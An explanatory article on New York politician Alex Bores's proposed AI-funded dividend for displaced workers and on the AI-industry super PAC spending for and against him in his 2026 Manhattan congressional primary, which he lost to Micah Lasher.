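In his op-ed, Bores lists three possible triggers: a sustained fall in labor force participation, falling or stagnant wages in affected sectors, and a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth. Once the economy crossed the thresholds, money would go to direct payments, retraining and education, and government oversight of AI. He wants the triggers to be automatic so that politicians cannot decide when to pay. But they would have to be designed carefully, because a simple threshold could start payments that have nothing to do with AI. Labor force participation in the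 United States, for example, has fallen since 2000 largely because the population is aging.

Bores does not give thresholds, a tax rate or a payment size in the op-ed, so nobody can yet say what a family would receive. For example, paying every American adult $1,000 a year would cost roughly $270 billion annually. A 10% tax on AI sales would raise that much only if customers spent $2.7 trillion a year on AI, many times what they spend now.

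That matters because the first source of money is a "modest" tax on commercial use of AI, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Revenue would grow as companies used more AI. But tokens are a poor measure of lost jobs. A hospital that used AI to check scans a second time could pay as much as a company that used it to replace its call center. The op-ed also leaves unclear whether the tax would begin before the triggers were met. If it didn't, there would be no reserve when people started losing their jobs, and the plan would not work like insurance.

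The second source is warrants, which would let the government buy shares in leading AI companies at a fixed price well above today's. Suppose a share costs $100 and the warrant lets the government buy it for $500. If the price rises to $2,000, the government makes $1,500 a share, and if it never reaches $500, the warrant is worthless. Bores reasons that the companies would become that valuable only if they replaced human labor, which is when the public would most need the money. This is clever, but it covers only one scenario. If many companies sold equally good AI at low prices, workers could lose their jobs without any AI company becoming enormously profitable.

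Senator Bernie Sanders has a far more aggressive plan, described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The government would take a 50% stake in every company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue and put the shares in a public fund that would pay Americans a 5% dividend each year. Sanders would not wait for unemployment to rise. Warrants might be easier to pass because they would cost shareholders much less, but they would give the public nothing if an AI company did well without doing exceptionally well.

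Bores's third source is a change in the tax code. He calls the current code "exactly backwards" because companies can write off AI investments but pay extra taxes when they hire people. He leaves out that companies can deduct wages too. The clearest penalty on hiring is the employer's share of payroll tax, 7.65% of most wages. Cutting it would be fairly simple but would reduce the money available for the dividend. Bores would also limit write-offs for AI investment "when it leads to less work". This would be much harder to administer, because tax officials would have to judge what each company would have done without the software.

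Bores wants Congress to act before AI companies become much richer because he thinks it will be far harder to demand a stake in them afterwards. He told Axios that companies could show they meant their warnings about jobs by supporting the plan, and that the warnings were "window dressing" if they didn't.

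## Why did an AI super PAC target Bores, and did the money decide the race?

Leading the Future made Bores its first target because of the RAISE Act. It spent about $8.2 million against him through its affiliate Think Big, and he lost by about four percentage points. But super PACs supporting him spent more than twice as much, and the winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

### Leading the Future picks a target

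According to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is another donor. Journalists often call the group "OpenAI-linked" because of Brockman.

Leading the Future says it wants Congress to set one national framework for AI instead of leaving the matter to the states. It called any claim that it opposes regulation "flat wrong" in a statement quoted in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026). Its model is the crypto industry's 2024 campaign, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. The crypto industry spent over $130 million through super PACs that year and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Josh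 Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, had advised the crypto super PAC Fairshake.

Bores learned by phone on November 16, 2025, that the super PAC was targeting him. In his essay for The Nation, he writes that the group first pledged "millions" against him and raised the pledge to at least $10 million three weeks later. The group ultimately spent less than $10 million.

Leading the Future accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" American AI, Common Dreams reported. Bores replied on X that if the donors are scared of regulators who understand their business, "they are telling on themselves". He linked to his fundraising page in the same thread.

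The RAISE Act explains why Leading the Future noticed Bores, but not why it kept spending against him. Hochul had not yet signed the bill in November. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group later accepted the weaker version she signed. Most of its spending against Bores came after it had accepted that version.

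Beating Bores also gave the super PAC no assurance of a friendlier congressman. Lasher is listed second, after Bores, among the sponsors of the bill that the New York State Assembly passed. He also supports a moratorium on data centers. Think Big spent nothing for or against Lasher.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians, in this case that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Bores's spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said much the same in stronger words. A simpler explanation is that Bores had promised to do in Congress what he had done in Albany, and that he might get more done there than a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act because he wrote the bill and has a computer science degree. Both motives probably played a part, but only sending a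 signal explains why anyone would spend $8 million to replace one supporter of the act with another.

### The ads

Think Big's first ad, in late 2025, criticized Bores for supporting AI regulation. Later ads focused on his work at Palantir and the company's contract with ICE.

In a June 2025 poll cited by Janssen, 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, so an ad attacking it would have helped Bores. ICE, on the other hand, is deeply unpopular with Manhattan Democrats.

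Bores answered that he had never worked for ICE and had quit Palantir over the contract. His campaign also pointed out that Palantir's co-founder was helping to pay for the attacks. That reply was good politics, but it showed only that the attackers were hypocrites. The charge had some basis, since Bores did help lead Palantir's federal business while ICE was a customer, and his account of when and why he left leaves a question about the dates unresolved. Still, it was strange coming from a group whose stated concern was a national framework for AI.

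In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a legal complaint over Think Big's spending. It alleged that Think Big and a sister committee had used shell companies to hide whom they were paying. The group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) puts the whole network's fundraising at over $125 million. The complaint is about who received the money, so it does not cast doubt on the totals.

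### The money on the other side

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First, a network of super PACs, to counter Leading the Future. He pledged $50 million for candidates of both parties who support AI regulation. Public First's affiliate Jobs and Democracy PAC became the biggest spender in the race.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, in February 2026. Leading the Future said this made Bores the only candidate who was bought and paid for, and several of his opponents made similar criticisms. Jack Schlossberg told Bores at a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

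Carson told Brown and colleagues that his side had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. If so, Anthropic supplied 40% of the first $50 million. Outsiders can't tell what share of the pro-Bores ads Anthropic paid for, because its money went through a nonprofit that mixed it with other donations. Still, there would surely have been fewer ads without Anthropic's money.

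Both chambers passed the RAISE Act eight months before Anthropic's gift, and the act binds Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The fair worry was that a congressman who owed his seat to one AI company's money might later find it hard to vote against that company.

Several smaller groups also backed Bores:

- You Can Push Back, whose only known funder is Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor. Larsen put in $3.5 million and said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates.
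- Dream NYC, which got most of its early money from one Anthropic employee, who gave nearly $300,000. One of its ads was about Think Big's donors.
- Guardrails Alliance, which several progressive groups funded. Wimbish, a reporter for The American Prospect, described its first purchase, a pair of videos about the AI billionaires trying to stop Bores.

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to his campaign. As of early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $186,000 from Anthropic's staff, $73,800 from Google's and $57,500 from OpenAI's. The OpenAI donors were colleagues of Brockman, who was funding the effort to defeat Bores.

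Michael Bloomberg, Lasher's former boss, gave $10 million to a pro-Lasher super PAC called Stand for New York. But Lasher also faced attacks from Nuestro PAC, which says it represents Latino interests and spent more than $3 million against him in a race without a leading Latino candidate. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) traced some of Nuestro PAC's money to Somos PAC, which had recently received a large donation from a fund of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. City & State suspected that this spending was another part of the AI fight, but it was guessing based on the donor's identity.

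### What the filings show

The best figures come from reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, compiles them by committee. Its *Think Big* (2026) and updated *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) cover the period up to December 1. For the smaller committees, the table uses the latest amounts reported before the primary.

| Committee | Main source of money | Purpose | Amount |
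|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First network | For Bores | $15.03 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.5 million raised |
| Dream NYC | Mostly one Anthropic employee | For Bores | At least $0.58 million, early June |
| Guardrails Alliance | Progressive groups | For Bores | $0.29 million, June 18 |
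| Stand for New York | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million raised |
| Nuestro PAC | Somos PAC and others | Against Lasher | Over $3 million, June 19 |

The Guardrails figure is the sum of two estimates listed in Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026). The rows total a little over $40 million, which is consistent with press totals. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, counted more than $39 million on election night, including Bloomberg's money. Other reports gave lower totals because they counted only the AI-linked groups. For example, Rogelberg's $27 million is $19 million for Bores plus $8 million against him.

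Most of the other spending figures differ because they were reported at different times. The $7.6 million that many reports give for Think Big was its total about a week before the vote. Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported $13.1 million by election night, and later filings brought that to $15.03 million. Leading the Future told Janssen that groups allied with Anthropic had spent $21 million on Bores. That is close to the table's total of at least $19.4 million, although Leading the Future was counting Larsen and the progressive groups as Anthropic's allies.

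The timing of the spending matters as much as the totals, and Think Big spent most of its money earlier than Jobs and Democracy PAC did. Think Big's June 10 filing, in the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), shows $6.46 million spent against Bores so far that year, about four-fifths of the final amount. Jobs and Democracy PAC's FEC filing from the same day shows only $3.9 million. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent roughly $11 million, almost three-quarters of its total, in the last two weeks. Early voting began on June 13, so some people voted before they could see many of those ads.

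In other words, Bores had roughly equal amounts for and against him until early June, and then his side pulled far ahead.

### The polls and the result

Schlossberg, who had the most famous name, led most early polls, though Bores led one February poll by a point. By June 3, The Nation (2026) was reporting that Schlossberg and George Conway were losing support and that Bores had become Lasher's strongest opponent. A late-May poll cited in *NY-12 Candidates Court Older Voters in Tight Congressional Primary* had Lasher at 22% and Bores at 20%. More than half of those polled were undecided or preferred someone else.

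Lasher won the June 23 primary with 39.04% of the vote to Bores's 35.01%. Schlossberg had 10.79%, Nina Schwalbe 7.09% and Conway 6.09%. These are the Board of Elections' unofficial figures with 94% of scanners reporting, from PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler*. The certified percentages may differ slightly.

Both men gained at least 15 points after the late-May poll, and the gap between them barely changed. The $11 million that arrived for Bores in June did not put him ahead, but he might have fallen further behind without it.

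### Did the attacks beat him?

The argument that the ads decided the race rests on the margin. Bores would have won if just over 2% of voters had switched to him from Lasher, and months of ads about ICE could plausibly have moved that many Democrats. The attacks also came early. Bores's campaign bought its first ad in New York on May 11, according to AI Directory's summary of an article in The Verge, so for a long time many voters may have heard more from his opponents than from him.

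But outside groups spent more to help Bores than to help Lasher, about $22 million against $18 million, counting attacks on one man as help for the other. The amount of money alone therefore can't explain why Bores lost. The attacks could have beaten him only if they were far more effective per dollar than the ads on his side. That is possible, since early ads reach voters who have not made up their minds, but the polls do not show his support falling while Think Big spent most of its money.

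### Did they backfire?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash to its attacks lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. WNYC's *How Big AI money is shaping the marquee Manhattan congressional primary* similarly suggested that Bores's opponents had helped an obscure candidate by attacking him first.

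There is good evidence for this when it comes to money. Larsen says he got involved because of the threats, and Guardrails Alliance built its first ads around them. Being the industry's main target also brought Bores national coverage that a second-term Assembly member would not normally get.

The effect on votes is harder to show. A little-known candidate in a crowded field usually starts out polling in single digits and rises as weaker candidates fade, and Lasher rose without any help from Leading the Future. Bores had also raised $1.2 million on his first day, a month before the group named him as a target, so he already had some chance of winning.

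Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and he took this as a sign that it knew it was not responsible. Asked about Bores's loss, Vlasto said only that the group would continue to back candidates who support a national framework. Its reaction is weak evidence, because the group had little to celebrate even if its ads had worked. The winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

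Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the effect of the ads with the effect of the whole fight. The ads may have lost Bores votes among the people who saw them, while the coverage, donations and $19 million in friendly spending that came with the fight may have won him more.

### Or was it something else?

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)* (2026). Hochul and Bloomberg also backed him. Nadler's support probably helped him a lot, because older voters, who remember most of Nadler's long career, were expected to make up as much as 75% of the electorate. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, whose candidates won at least two of the city's other House primaries, stayed neutral.

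Lasher's campaign also had the highest share of donations from within the district among the four leading campaigns, City & State (2026) reported in February. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) described the result as the seat staying with the West Side, which is Lasher's base and was Nadler's.

Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community* (2026) puts more weight on Lasher's experience and on Israel, a main topic of the race in the country's most heavily Jewish district. The leading candidates mostly agreed on Israel, though, so the issue may have influenced voters more through trust than through policy differences.

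Voters had little reason to choose between the two men on AI. Both had put their names to the RAISE Act, and Talking Points Memo found that they differed more in style than in policy. Voters also do not seem to rank AI highly. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI came 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Carson called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and said before the vote that his side would win either way.

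The endorsements and Lasher's base probably best explain why he finished first, and the AI fight may well explain why Bores came so close. But one race cannot prove either explanation. To measure what the ads did, a researcher would need to know how the same voters would have acted if Leading the Future had stayed out of the race, which nobody can observe. Nadler's endorsement, Bloomberg's millions and the AI groups' ads all reached voters over the same few months. Both sides also reacted to each other and to the polls, so a candidate's improving chances could attract spending as well as result from it.

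Other races are little help in judging whether the money mattered. Rogelberg counted 35 elections with AI money, but Kovacevich told her that the groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. New York's was the only race up to then in which the two sides had fought over the same seat. Sending mailers to randomly chosen households and comparing their votes with those of other households would give better evidence, as would repeated polls that recorded which ads people had seen.

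### Who Decides

On September 15, 2026, Bores launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that does not use super PAC advertising. It had already raised $10 million, and he wants to raise another $20 million in 2027, before the 2028 elections. The $30 million total would be less than a quarter of what Leading the Future's network had raised by May 2026. Bores told Gioino that he was not trying to outspend the network, though he wished he could.

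He plans to work in 11 battleground states through organizations that are already active there and trusted by Democrats. Who Decides would help each group write its own AI agenda, and the groups would then agree on "a shared floor" of things they all want. This resembles the coalition behind the RAISE Act, whose members cared about quite different AI issues.

He reasons that voters already know what they think about Medicare or the Green New Deal, but on AI "even the questions" are still open, so a group that enters the debate early can help decide what it is about. AI's low ranking among voters' concerns supports this, since opinions are easier to shape when people have hardly thought about the issue.

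Bores said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, as had 16 members of Congress in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. All of them were Democrats. He says he would talk to anyone, but a nonprofit that works through groups Democrats trust will have trouble attracting Republicans, and it could help turn AI into a partisan issue. That would hurt his cause, because most Republicans now agree with him that the government has done too little.
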